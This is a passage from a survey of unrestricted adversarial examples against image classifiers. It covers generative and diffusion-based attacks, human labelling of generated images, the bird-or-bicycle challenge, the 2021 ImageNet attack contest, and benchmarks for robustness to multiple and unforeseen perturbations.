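- **L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0):** penalises moving any of the vector's m numbers more than ε from a random starting vector z⁰. Without it, the search might return the same picture every time.
- **L₂ = −log c(s | g(z, s)):** falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the picture shows the intended class.

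Only the L₂ term directly tests for the correct label. On MNIST, Song and colleagues set its weight to zero and relied on the generator to produce the requested digit. A second version of the attack also adds a limited amount of pixel noise to the generated image.

They tested the attack on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on celebrity faces labelled as male or female (CelebA), because people can label these images easily. Five online workers labelled each generated image and could also mark it as illegitimate or as belonging to no class. The majority vote counted as the correct label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

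Two of the MNIST models had certified defences, which guarantee a maximum error rate under L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. The others had adversarial training. The table gives results without added noise.

| Model | Generated images that people gave the intended label | Success of norm-bounded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 86.6% | at most 35.0% |
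| MNIST, certified by Kolter and Wong | 88.8% | at most 5.8% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 85.2% | 10.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 84.2% | 59.9% |
| CelebA, adversarial training | 91.1% | 20.5% |

Song and colleagues called both kinds of figure success rates, but the two measure different things. The generated images had all fooled the model before anyone labelled them, because the program kept restarting from new random vectors until it found an error. The 85.2% is the share of those images that people accepted, and does not include failed searches. The norm-bounded figures are the shares of existing images that an attack could turn into errors. The experiment establishes that these models make many errors on recognisable images outside the norm ball. As Song and colleagues pointed out, it does not refute the certificates, because those cover only small perturbations.

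### Who made the mistake?

A generated image has no labelled original nearby, so when the classifier disagrees with the intended label, either could be wrong. People rejected the intended label for 9% to 16% of the images in the table, and much more often for some digits. Among images made to attack the two certified models, they accepted 97% and 96% of the intended 8s but only 48% and 57% of the intended 1s. All five workers agreed on only about half of the images, so some of the accepted ones may have been ambiguous.

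Song and colleagues offered a theoretical reason to blame the classifier rather than the generator. The generator turns a short latent vector into an image with many pixel values, which the classifier reduces to a few outputs. For random linear functions with bounded weights, they derived a limit on how far a small input change can move the average output, and this limit rises with the number of inputs. If trained networks behave similarly, a small change to the latent vector is more likely to make the classifier err than to make the generator draw the wrong thing. They acknowledged that this argument requires strong assumptions, and a trained network's weights are far from random.

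As a classifier improves, the generator causes a larger share of the disagreements between the digit it was meant to draw and the classifier's label. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time and a classifier mislabels 1% of correctly drawn digits. The generator then causes about half of the disagreements. If the classifier's error rate falls to 0.1%, the generator's share rises to about 91%. These figures apply to random samples, but an attack that searches for disagreements can exploit either network's mistakes. Without human labels, a strong classifier could therefore look as easy to fool as a weak one.

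*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) counts an attack as successful only if people give the image the same label that the generator was given, since the generator could otherwise produce an image of the target class instead. Automated validators are a poor substitute for human labelling, since *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) reports that they accept images from generative models that people may find invalid or label differently.

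Even when a generated image has the right label, a model's error on it may be an ordinary failure on unfamiliar data. When Song and colleagues paired generated digits with real ones, people picked out the generated digit 77% to 78% of the time. They picked out PGD images 88% to 93% of the time when the perturbations were strong enough to fool the same models about as often. The generated digits therefore looked more natural than heavily perturbed ones but still differed from the training data. Song and colleagues attributed both kinds of attack to covariate shift, in which the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data.

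Their transfer test suggests that unfamiliarity was not the whole explanation. They took the digits that had fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept those that people had accepted, and gave them to other networks. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% of real digits. The two certified networks labelled 77.1% and 84.3% correctly. If the digits had just been too strange for classifiers, the ordinary network should have done much worse. A more direct test would compare a model's accuracy on random generated images with its accuracy on those found by the search, but the published tables do not include that comparison.

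An error caused by unfamiliar data still counts as an adversarial example under the formal definition, and an attacker can still use it. The distinction matters more to a defender, who might fix a general weakness on generated images by adding some of these images to the training data, but would need a different defence against an attacker who can search for new errors.

### Recolouring with a neural network

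GANs of the time were hard to train on datasets as varied as ImageNet. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by recolouring real photographs with a network that adds colour to greyscale pictures. The network receives the photograph's lightness, which preserves its shapes, and a set of colour hints at chosen points. The attacker uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the wrong label.

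Large colour changes look odd on some objects. Bhattad and colleagues therefore took 50 initial colour hints from parts of the original image where the colouring network was confident, such as a grey road, and left more freedom where many colours are plausible, such as an umbrella. With full knowledge of an ImageNet classifier, they made it output a chosen wrong label 99.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the simpler hue and saturation shift. They also built an attack that borrows texture from a picture of the target class.

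They then tried the recoloured images on a different ImageNet network, fooling an ordinary version 14.1% of the time and an adversarially trained version 12.5% of the time. Two pixel attacks and the warping attack of Xiao and colleagues fooled the adversarially trained version only about 1.4% of the time. Nobody had optimised the images for this network, so the figures are better evidence of how little adversarial training helped than of what a direct attack could do.

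People shown a recoloured photograph beside its original for three seconds chose the recoloured one as more realistic 47.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. As in Zhao and colleagues' pilot study, they were asked about realism, not about what the picture showed.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in most of this work. They learn to remove noise from pictures, and generate a new one by starting with pure noise and removing a little at each step, guided by a class label or text prompt. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, also used the attacked classifier's gradient to push the unfinished picture towards a wrong label. They tested the method on MNIST and ImageNet. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes a variant that also blends in a reference image at each step.

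Using a classifier to guide image generation can produce something close to the norm-bounded attack it was supposed to replace. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) compared images generated with and without this guidance and found that they could differ by only a small perturbation. The guided image has no original in any dataset, but the classifier may be failing for the same reason as under a norm-bounded attack.

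Collins and colleagues wanted to produce errors more like those that models make on real photographs. They suspected that many such errors come from misleading context, as when a model that associates sharks with the sea mislabels a shark lying on sand. Their method steers the diffusion model towards a mixture of the true and wrong classes. It also averages the classifier's response over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens the effect of tiny perturbations. The resulting images fooled other classifiers much more often than images from earlier methods did. But a picture that deliberately includes features of the wrong class is more likely to leave people unsure of the true class.

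Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, described an attack that does not need the classifier's gradient. It converts a real photograph into the diffusion model's internal representation, then rebuilds it step by step, trying small changes and using the classifier's output probabilities to choose among them. With 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best attack that relied on transfer from other models. Steering the picture towards the classifier's second choice made the attack stronger but could add features of that class, so Chen and colleagues proposed an alternative that makes only a small change to the encoded prompt.

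### How recent work checks the images

Chen and colleagues measure image quality with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's activations over two sets of images. Collins and colleagues use FID to compare their images with natural errors. FID describes whole sets, so it cannot establish that a particular picture still shows a church.

Measures of this kind can even be misleading about realism. *SCOOTER* reports a study in which 346 people each rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacks had to fool an ImageNet network that had undergone L-infinity adversarial training. Three of the six attacks changed colours, including *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which recolours each part of a picture using colours common in real scenes. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, used diffusion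 models. GPT-4o also rated the pictures on the same scale.

| Attack | Success against the network | Mean human rating, attacked images | Mean human rating, real images | Attacked images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
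| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

People noticed all six attacks. The least noticeable one, AdvPP, rarely fooled the network, while Natural Color Fool nearly always did but got the lowest ratings. Natural Color Fool still ranked best on eight automatic measures combined. The contrast with Bhattad and colleagues' own study may arise because they attacked an undefended network, which probably takes smaller changes to fool.

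The formal definition in *SCOOTER* requires people to give the original and altered images the same label. The participants rated only how modified each picture looked, which doesn't test this, because a person can notice that a lizard has turned red and still call it a lizard. The definition also requires the altered images to look about as genuine as real ones. Song and colleagues' definition has no such requirement, and many of the attackers Gilmer and colleagues described would not need to meet it. ACA raises the more serious doubt about labels, because its outputs were entirely new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals.

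*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) assesses validity and label preservation separately. People first judge whether a generated image that fooled the classifier is valid, meaning that it could occur in the real world. The benchmark then counts how many of the valid images keep their intended label. This is closer to what the formal definition requires than a realism score, but it needs human labour that the norm ball had made unnecessary.

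Some newer work uses other models to judge the images. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes an attack on software that maps roads from a car's cameras. Two vision-language models rated 80% to 84% of the attacked scenes as realistic, compared with 96% to 98% of unmodified ones. GPT-4o's difficulty with AdvPP is a reason to treat such ratings with caution. The researchers also chalked the main patterns onto a closed road and filmed it. As predicted, the software missed real road features or reported false ones. The researchers knew the road's layout, so they could recognise these errors without relying on a generator or a vote.

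## The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge

When an attacker can submit any image, only people can settle what it shows. In September 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* proposed a contest with human judges and prize money for both attackers and defenders. Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain wrote the paper with Paul Christiano of OpenAI. Defenders would try to build a classifier that never makes a confident mistake. The classifier may abstain, but it makes a confident mistake if it gives an image a different label from the one all the human judges chose.

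The challenge was meant to address accidents as well as attacks. A self-driving car that is wrongly confident the road is empty endangers people whether or not anyone is trying to fool it. A home assistant can ask when it is unsure who should receive a private message, but if it is confident and wrong, it will send the message to the wrong person.

In another contest that year, attackers had to find the smallest change that would fool a classifier (AIcrowd, *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, 2018). In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) instead told attackers they could photograph birds, render them in 3D, combine pictures in editing software or generate new ones with a neural network.

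### How few images the norm balls contain

In an appendix, Brown and colleagues estimated what share of all possible images a norm-bounded attacker can use. They considered images 229 pixels square, or 52,441 pixels, with 256 possible values for each pixel. An L-infinity budget of 16 steps leaves about 32 values per pixel. With 40,152 test images, and assuming that their norm balls do not overlap, the share is at most

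40,152 × 32^52,441 / 256^52,441 = 40,152 × 8^(−52,441) ≈ 10^(−47,354)

The paper gives the result as about 10^(−4,494), which does not follow from its formula. The formula is also slightly off, because moving up to 16 steps either way allows 33 values. Correcting this raises the share to about 10^(−46,653). Counting three colour values for each pixel, with 32 options each, instead lowers it to about 10^(−142,072). The number of test images hardly matters, since a million times as many would change the exponent by only 6.

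Even with these corrections, the balls contain almost none of the possible images. But nearly all possible images are noise that nobody could label, and the contest excludes those too. The share of recognisable images that lie inside the balls would be more useful, but nobody knows how to calculate it.

### Birds and bicycles

The contest used a new task with two classes, birds and bicycles. Brown and colleagues wanted a task in which people could reliably label any image and ordinary machine learning models would score perfectly when not under attack. They also wanted it to be too hard for hand-written rules. If contestants had to reverse a string of letters using machine learning, for instance, the best entries would probably be ordinary programs that barely met the definition of machine learning.

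The photographs came from OpenImages, a large public collection. At least three people would check each image an attacker submitted, and all had to be certain that it contained one of the two objects and not the other. The largest bird or bicycle had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or outside the frame. Toys, drawings and sculptures did not count, although photorealistic computer renderings did. The rules excluded a bird riding a bicycle as ambiguous and an aerial view of a park as not obvious enough.

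Brown and Olsson said they discarded such images to make the contest as easy as possible for defenders. The exclusions also make the contest less unrestricted than its name suggests. An image of a bicycle half hidden behind a parked van would not count, although a self-driving car has to deal with that situation.

### Requirements for a defence

A defence could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and could use any method to decide when to abstain. To stop it from always abstaining, the organisers would test it on a private set of clean images. The main text requires 80% accuracy on this set, while the detailed rules require perfect accuracy on 80% of it. The detailed version is stricter because, on 1,000 clean images, a model could abstain on 200 but would have to label the other 800 correctly.

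Each new defence also had to withstand every adversarial image submitted so far. Defenders had to publish the trained model and readable code, including the training code, so attackers would have full white-box access. A defence only had to process one image a minute on a single graphics processor.

Prizes depended on staking, which attached a small reward to breaking a particular defence. Every few weeks, a review board would stake the defences it thought had some chance of surviving. A team could also stake its own defence by putting up the attacker's reward, which would be refunded if nobody broke it. Half the prize pool would go to the first staked defence to survive 90 days, and the other half would pay for the attackers' rewards. The organisers planned to decide the size of the pool later.

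### What happens to a submitted image

Suppose an attacker downloads a staked defence and tests it on their own computer with rendered images of bicycles. The model confidently labels a red bicycle in long grass as a bird, so the attacker uploads that image.

At the end of Friday, the organisers collect and publish all that week's images, then send them to the human labellers. If any labeller is unsure about the red bicycle, the image is rejected and the defence stands. If all the labellers are certain that it is a bicycle, the defence is broken, and the attacker receives the reward or shares it with any other team that broke the same defence that week.

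The defenders can appeal if they think an image is ambiguous. The review board then asks more people to label it or decides itself. An attacker can appeal a rejection in exceptional cases, but would usually find it easier to upload a similar image. Before awarding the main prize, the board would also re-examine every image the labellers had rejected, in case one should have counted.

The limit of ten submissions a day hardly restricts attackers. Because they have the model, they can search through millions of images privately and upload only those that fool it. They can test everything in advance except whether the labellers will agree.

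### Objections to the rules

The abstention rule seems to reward a model for abstaining on anything unusual. Brown and colleagues accepted this and wrote that a model could abstain on every adversarial input. A model that recognised only the images in the private test set would be cheating, and the organisers reserved the right to run extra tests to detect this.

Abstaining on unusual images is still hard, because the model has to recognise what is unusual, and an attacker who has its code can search for images it wrongly accepts as ordinary. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated several methods for detecting adversarial examples in this way. The attacker can also submit unmodified photographs, and the model is allowed to abstain on only about a fifth of these.

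However, the rules do not measure how useful the winning model would be. It might abstain on every tilted bicycle and every bird in strange light. An unnecessary abstention might make a self-driving car brake in traffic, whereas a home assistant would only have to ask one extra question.

The rule that one mistake breaks a defence is also severe, because a model that errs on one clear image in a million loses just as one that errs on every tenth does. The organisers considered smaller prizes for defences that lasted less than 90 days, but survival time also depends on how hard people try to break a defence, which in turn depends on the size of the reward. Surviving 90 days would not have been conclusive either, since adversarial logit pairing lasted about four months before other researchers broke it.

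The case for the rule is that an attacker who finds one mistake can often reuse it. Goodfellow predicted in 2019 that the contest's winner would probably need a defence against such reuse, and noted that the proposal had not suggested one. The rule is too strict, though, for a system whose attackers get only one or two attempts.

The task is also far from any real use of machine learning. Nobody profits from making a model classify a bicycle as a bird, and few real attackers have a model's full code. The task lacks the real system and motivated attacker that Gilmer and colleagues had asked for, so in that respect it is no better than the norm-bounded threat model.

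Olsson's post *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* (2019) suggests a reply. Olsson distinguishes problems that matter because nobody knows how to solve them from descriptions of actual attackers, and observes that journalists and policymakers often confuse the two. One reader doubted that researchers themselves make the distinction clearly, and suggested that some present a puzzle as a practical threat to help them get published. The challenge is easier to defend as an unsolved problem than as a description of real attackers, because if nobody can build a model that reliably tells birds from bicycles, there is little reason to trust one with a harder task.

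*Position*, which Carlini co-wrote several years later, makes a similar distinction. It asks researchers to state whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to understand adversarial machine learning, and recommends narrow, formal problems for the second purpose. The challenge only partly fits that advice. Its task is small and its test of success is precise, but it sets no limit on the attacks, so a defender cannot run a standard search for the worst case before submitting.

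### The warm-up

Before opening the contest to attackers, the organisers asked defenders to beat three fixed attacks:

- **Rotations and shifts:** 1,000 images, found by grid search.
- **SPSA:** 1,000 images changed within an L-infinity ball. The attack estimates the gradient from small changes in the model's output probabilities.
- **Boundary attack:** 100 images with small L2 changes. The attack needs only the model's decisions, and moves along the boundary between the two labels.

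The table shows the main results from the organisers' public leaderboard, which later also included common corruptions such as noise and blur. The figures are accuracy at 80% coverage, where coverage is the share of images on which the model does not abstain.

| Task and defence | Clean | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA (L-infinity) | Boundary attack (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
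| Two-class MNIST, undefended | 100% | not listed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-class MNIST, PGD adversarial training | 100% | not listed | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Bird-or-bicycle, network trained on extra images for the task | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Bird-or-bicycle, network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Bird-or-bicycle, TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
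| Bird-or-bicycle, LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four rows are the organisers' own baselines. An earlier version of the leaderboard, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018), has the two MNIST scores for SPSA swapped, with 19.6% for the undefended network. The later order is more plausible, because PGD adversarial training is meant to resist L-infinity changes. This training gave no protection against rotations and shifts.

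The ImageNet-trained network had the opposite weakness, with high accuracy on rotated pictures and almost none under SPSA. On rotated pictures, it did far better than the ordinary ImageNet classifier that Engstrom and colleagues tested with grid search, which was only 31.4% accurate. This may be partly because this task has only two very different classes, while on ImageNet confusing two breeds of dog counts as an error.

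Brown and colleagues expected people to find ways of beating the fixed attacks without solving the problem, and supplied an example. Their "uninteresting" defence adds a little random noise to each image (with a standard deviation of 0.05), then reports 1 for the more likely class and 0 for the other. The noise keeps shifting the boundary slightly, so the boundary attack cannot follow it. Outputs of exactly 0 or 1 hide the small changes in probability that SPSA needs to estimate a gradient. These few lines of code completely stopped both attacks, but not the rotation attack, which tries every combination on its grid.

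### Whether the contest opened

The first strong entry, TRADESv2, came from Hongyang Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University and Xin Li of Lehigh University in January 2019. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The entry scored below 100% against two of the attacks, and its code was not public.

In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% in every column and published its code. The defence was called LLR, which is also the name of a method Qin had helped develop that trains a model so that its loss changes almost linearly around each training image. This is meant to prevent the bumpy loss surfaces that had made adversarial logit pairing look robust. Uesato had helped introduce the use of SPSA to attack defended models.

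The organisers announced that this entry claimed to solve the warm-up, and that they were checking it with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The public record seems to end there. It contains no opening date, staked defence, attacker's submission, prize award or cancellation notice, so the contest phase appears never to have opened. It is unclear why it stalled.

A perfect score in the warm-up falls well short of the contest's goal. A model that makes no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen images could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.3% on similar images. At that rate, an attacker who could test images privately would find a mistake after a few hundred attempts on average, without using the freedom the contest was meant to allow. The LLR defence never faced attackers who had studied its code and could submit any image.

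### The 2021 contest on ImageNet

A later contest did take place, but it tested only attackers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao et al., 2021) describes how contestants altered 15,000 ImageNet photographs, 15 from each class, to fool models chosen by the organisers. The contestants altered the images offline and usually tested them on other models first, hoping they would also fool the organisers' models.

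The contest had three stages, each with 5,000 photographs. In the first two, a computer scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by scores based on FID and LPIPS. The organisers added LPIPS, which compares each altered photograph with its original, to stop contestants from submitting other people's pictures that already fooled the models, entries they called meaningless in this competition. Brown and colleagues, however, would have accepted such a picture if it clearly showed a bird or a bicycle.

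In the final stage, five people compared each successful image with its original and voted on whether its meaning had changed. Five people also rated its quality on a five-point scale. A successful image scored nothing if its meaning had changed, and otherwise up to 1 point depending on its quality. The best possible total was 5,000, and the winning team scored 2,210.

The winners were Fangcheng Liu, Chao Zhang and Hongyang Zhang, who had also worked on TRADESv2. Although the contest had no norm limit, they used small L-infinity changes. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, explain the method, which gives each photograph its own budget:

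1. Divide the available models into a training group and a validation group.
2. Attack the training group with a small budget, starting at 4 steps out of 255.
3. Check the result on the validation group. If those models now give the correct label a probability below 1%, stop.
4. Otherwise, continue the attack with the next larger budget, up to 64 steps.

The validation group stands in for the unknown target, so the attack stops when the change is probably just large enough to transfer. This gives an automatic way to set a separate radius for each image, which Sharif and colleagues lacked, but the radius depends on what fools a model, not on what people can see.

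The scores suggest that the winners came first by preserving image quality. They report an average quality of 2.85 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for the runner-up. Combined with the final scores, these figures imply that the winners fooled the target on about 78% of the photographs and the runner-up on about 92%. The fourth-placed team succeeded on 95.5%, but its images lost more points for quality.

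Chen and colleagues credited the runner-up's position to the good visual quality of its images. Its success rate seems to explain the position better, since the fifth-placed team had almost the same average image quality but a success rate of only 78.4%.

Three of the top five teams limited their changes with an L-infinity norm. The fourth-placed team tried many kinds of attack in the first stage and chose the L-infinity attack because it received a higher machine score. The second-placed team altered the fine detail of each picture, where people are less likely to notice changes. The third-placed team used LPIPS and mean squared error to keep its images close to the originals.

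The contest removed the fixed budget, but contestants still started from an original image, and the rules rewarded staying close to it, first through LPIPS and then through side-by-side quality ratings. Contestants therefore had good reason to return to methods from norm-bounded research, so these results do not show that small changes are the best choice for an attacker who is free to do anything.

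Accounts differ on how many teams took part. Liu and colleagues write that they finished first out of 1,559 teams, while the organisers counted 3,007 submissions from around one hundred teams. The figure of 1,559 probably includes teams that registered but never submitted.

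## Training and testing against attacks not known in advance

Human judges are too slow and expensive to consult each time a researcher adjusts a defence. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues suggested a cheaper test. Researchers would list families of changes that leave an image's content intact, such as scribbles on the background, and keep one or more families out of training. The defence's accuracy on the omitted families would give some idea of how it might perform on changes nobody had thought of.

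Keeping some families out of training matters because a network can learn to handle one kind of distortion but not others. Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from bots, which networks trained on it can read better than people can. Gilmer and colleagues also considered a measure that would place every change on a scale, from invisible changes to those that destroy the content. But the best available measures, such as LPIPS, were neural networks, which attackers can fool too.

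They thought held-out families were more practical, but did not consider them a sufficient test for a system that faces an intelligent attacker. For attackers who can build an input from scratch, they advised starting with one concrete threat, where the best protection might not involve the classifier. For instance, a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command.

### Training on several kinds of attack

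A defender who can list the likely attacks can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried two ways to do this. For each training image, they ran every attack on the list. Their "max" strategy trained the network only on the attacked version with the highest loss, while their "avg" strategy trained it on all the attacked versions. They measured accuracy against an attacker who tries every attack on each image and wins if any of them works.

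One experiment combined L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 with the rotations and shifts from Engstrom and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Attacks used in training | Unmodified images | L-infinity | Rotations and shifts | Attacker may use either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
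| Both, "avg" | 93.6% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Training on both attacks helped a lot, but a single network that matched the networks trained on each attack alone could have scored up to 71.0% in the last column. The shortfall was larger on MNIST, where the attacks used L-infinity, L2 and L1 changes (the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes). Networks trained on only one of these types kept 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy, respectively, against attacks of that type. The best network trained on all three kept only 52.4% against an attacker who could choose among them.

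Misleading gradients caused part of this shortfall. The MNIST networks learned to ignore any brightness below the L-infinity budget, which works well against an L-infinity attacker because most pixels are black and the attacker cannot raise them above that threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can cause errors by pushing a few pixels over it. The gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so the gradient attacks used in training missed these errors, while attacks that need only the model's decisions found them.

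Tramèr and Boneh also used an artificial task to prove that a conflict between attacks can be unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the correct label. It also has many weak features that are mostly noise but lean slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average lean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of 100, so it gives the right label about 98% of the time.

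An L-infinity attacker who can move every feature by 0.04 shifts that sum by 400 and reverses it, so a model that relies on the weak features fails. The strong feature hardly changes under this attack. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can move the sum by only 2 but can flip the strong feature, so a model that relies on that feature fails. Averaged over the two attacks, no model does better than guessing. The proof covers only this task, which is much simpler than classifying real images, but the networks trained on real images showed a milder version of the same trade-off.

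The method assumes that the attacker uses one listed attack at a time, at the listed strength. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a rotation and shift with pixel changes, splitting the allowed strength between them, the "max" network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Training time also grows in proportion to the number of attacks on the list.

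This conflict persists in recent defences. One that Xie and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 kept 30.3% accuracy under a colour attack but only 4.7% under an L-infinity attack, the reverse of the imbalance in the defence discussed earlier. They explain the conflict using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small pixel perturbation raises the loss in proportion to the gradient's overall length, while a small colour change raises it in proportion to the part of the gradient along colour directions.

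Suppose the direction that separates two classes has a colour component of 0.6 and a non-colour component of 0.8, and the network has to respond to it with a strength of at least 1. A gradient of length 1 is enough for a network that can use both components, but a network that ignores colour needs a gradient of length 1/0.8, or 1.25, which makes it 25% more sensitive to pixel perturbations.

Their own defence, TaFD, tries to avoid the conflict by adapting to the type of attack. Pixel perturbations mostly alter fine detail, while colour changes affect broad areas. A small classifier uses this difference to predict which group of attacks an image may have undergone, and the main network applies filters specialised for that group. TaFD kept 37.4% accuracy under the colour attack and 13.6% under the L-infinity attack. This is a better balance, but its accuracy is still at most 13.6% against an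 attacker who can choose between the two. The groups also come from known attacks, so TaFD has to treat a new kind of attack as if it belonged to one of them.

### Scoring defences on attacks they have not met

Tramèr and Boneh mostly tested networks on the same attacks used in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, measured how far protection against one attack carries over to others. They used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and five types of attack: L-infinity, L2, L1, warps, and changes to the numbers that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels. Each type came in six or seven strengths, making 32 attacks.

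Training on large warps improved accuracy against them but reduced it against every other type of attack. L2 training protected slightly less well than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks, but better against all others. The apparent result could also depend on the attack strengths chosen, since almost any defence looks general against a weak attack.

Kang and colleagues (2019) turned these comparisons into a benchmark in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They asked defenders not to train on its six attacks: L1 changes, warps, JPEG changes, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Gilmer and colleagues had suggested random transformations, whereas these attacks use gradients to find the most damaging version of each change. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than those in heavy random snowfall but caused more errors.

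The benchmark scores a model M against an attack A at six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy the researchers could get by training a standard network on that same attack. A score of 50 therefore means the model is half as accurate under the attack as the best network trained on it. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

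An ordinary network scored 14.0. L-infinity training raised this to 42.3 at a budget of 4 steps out of 255, but only to 37.5 at 16 steps. Over the same range, the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, so a researcher who ran only the usual test would have seen steady improvement. L2 training scored 50.7, the highest of any single norm, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 86.7% to 76.8%. Training on both norms scored 50.9 and took twice as much computing.

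Some methods helped without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy.

These attacks are unforeseen only because defenders agree not to use them. In a 2023 revision, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks, eight for the main score and eleven for tuning defences. The new attacks include wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and uneven pixelation. Each applies a function A(x, δ) to an image x, where δ is a list of settings, such as the settings for the waves that form the wood grain. The attacker adjusts δ with PGD, keeping ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

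The benchmark therefore still has a norm ball, but the ball limits the attack's settings rather than the change to the pixels. This makes the attacks fast, precise and easy to adjust. It also means the attacker starts from a given photograph and stays within a fixed strength, as under the standard rules. The researchers ran a human study to check that the images kept their meaning at medium strength, the level used for the main score.

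The new score is the average accuracy under the eight attacks. A standard ImageNet network scored 1.6%, compared with 10.0% after L-infinity training and 13.9% after L2 training. DINOv2, the general-purpose model whose errors under small shifts Shifman and Weiss studied, scored 27.7%, slightly above the 25.8% of the best adversarially trained model in the main comparison. Large-scale training on ordinary pictures apparently helped about as much as training on attacks.

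An average can make a model look safer than it is. The large network ConvNeXt-V2 scored 19.2% overall but 0.0% against the JPEG attack, so an attacker who knows this can fool it every time. DINOv2's lowest score was 14.2%, against the snow attack. The average would describe a system's security if attackers picked their methods at random, but the stricter measure of Tramèr and Boneh is more informative when they pick whatever works.

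### Training within a perceptual distance

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried to avoid relying on a list of attacks. They trained on the worst image within a fixed LPIPS distance of each original, hoping this would cover most changes that people cannot see, whatever their type. Their study of online workers gives some support for this choice. Participants saw two images for a second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the share of pairs that people called different correlated at 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance. Because this correlation is between averages for whole types of attack, LPIPS distance could still be a poor measure of what people see in individual images.

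Moving an image back inside an LPIPS ball is difficult, because a neural network defines the ball's shape. The researchers' strongest attack uses a penalty instead. It looks for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise L(x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with distance outside it, and the attack adjusts λ until it finds an error within the limit. Training uses a faster version that sometimes leaves the ball.

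They tested networks on the 100-class subset of ImageNet against five attacks: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warps and recolouring. The perceptually trained network had not been trained against any of them. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can use any of the five, and when the attacker searches the LPIPS ball directly.

| Training | Unmodified images | Any of the five attacks | Search of the LPIPS ball |
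|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
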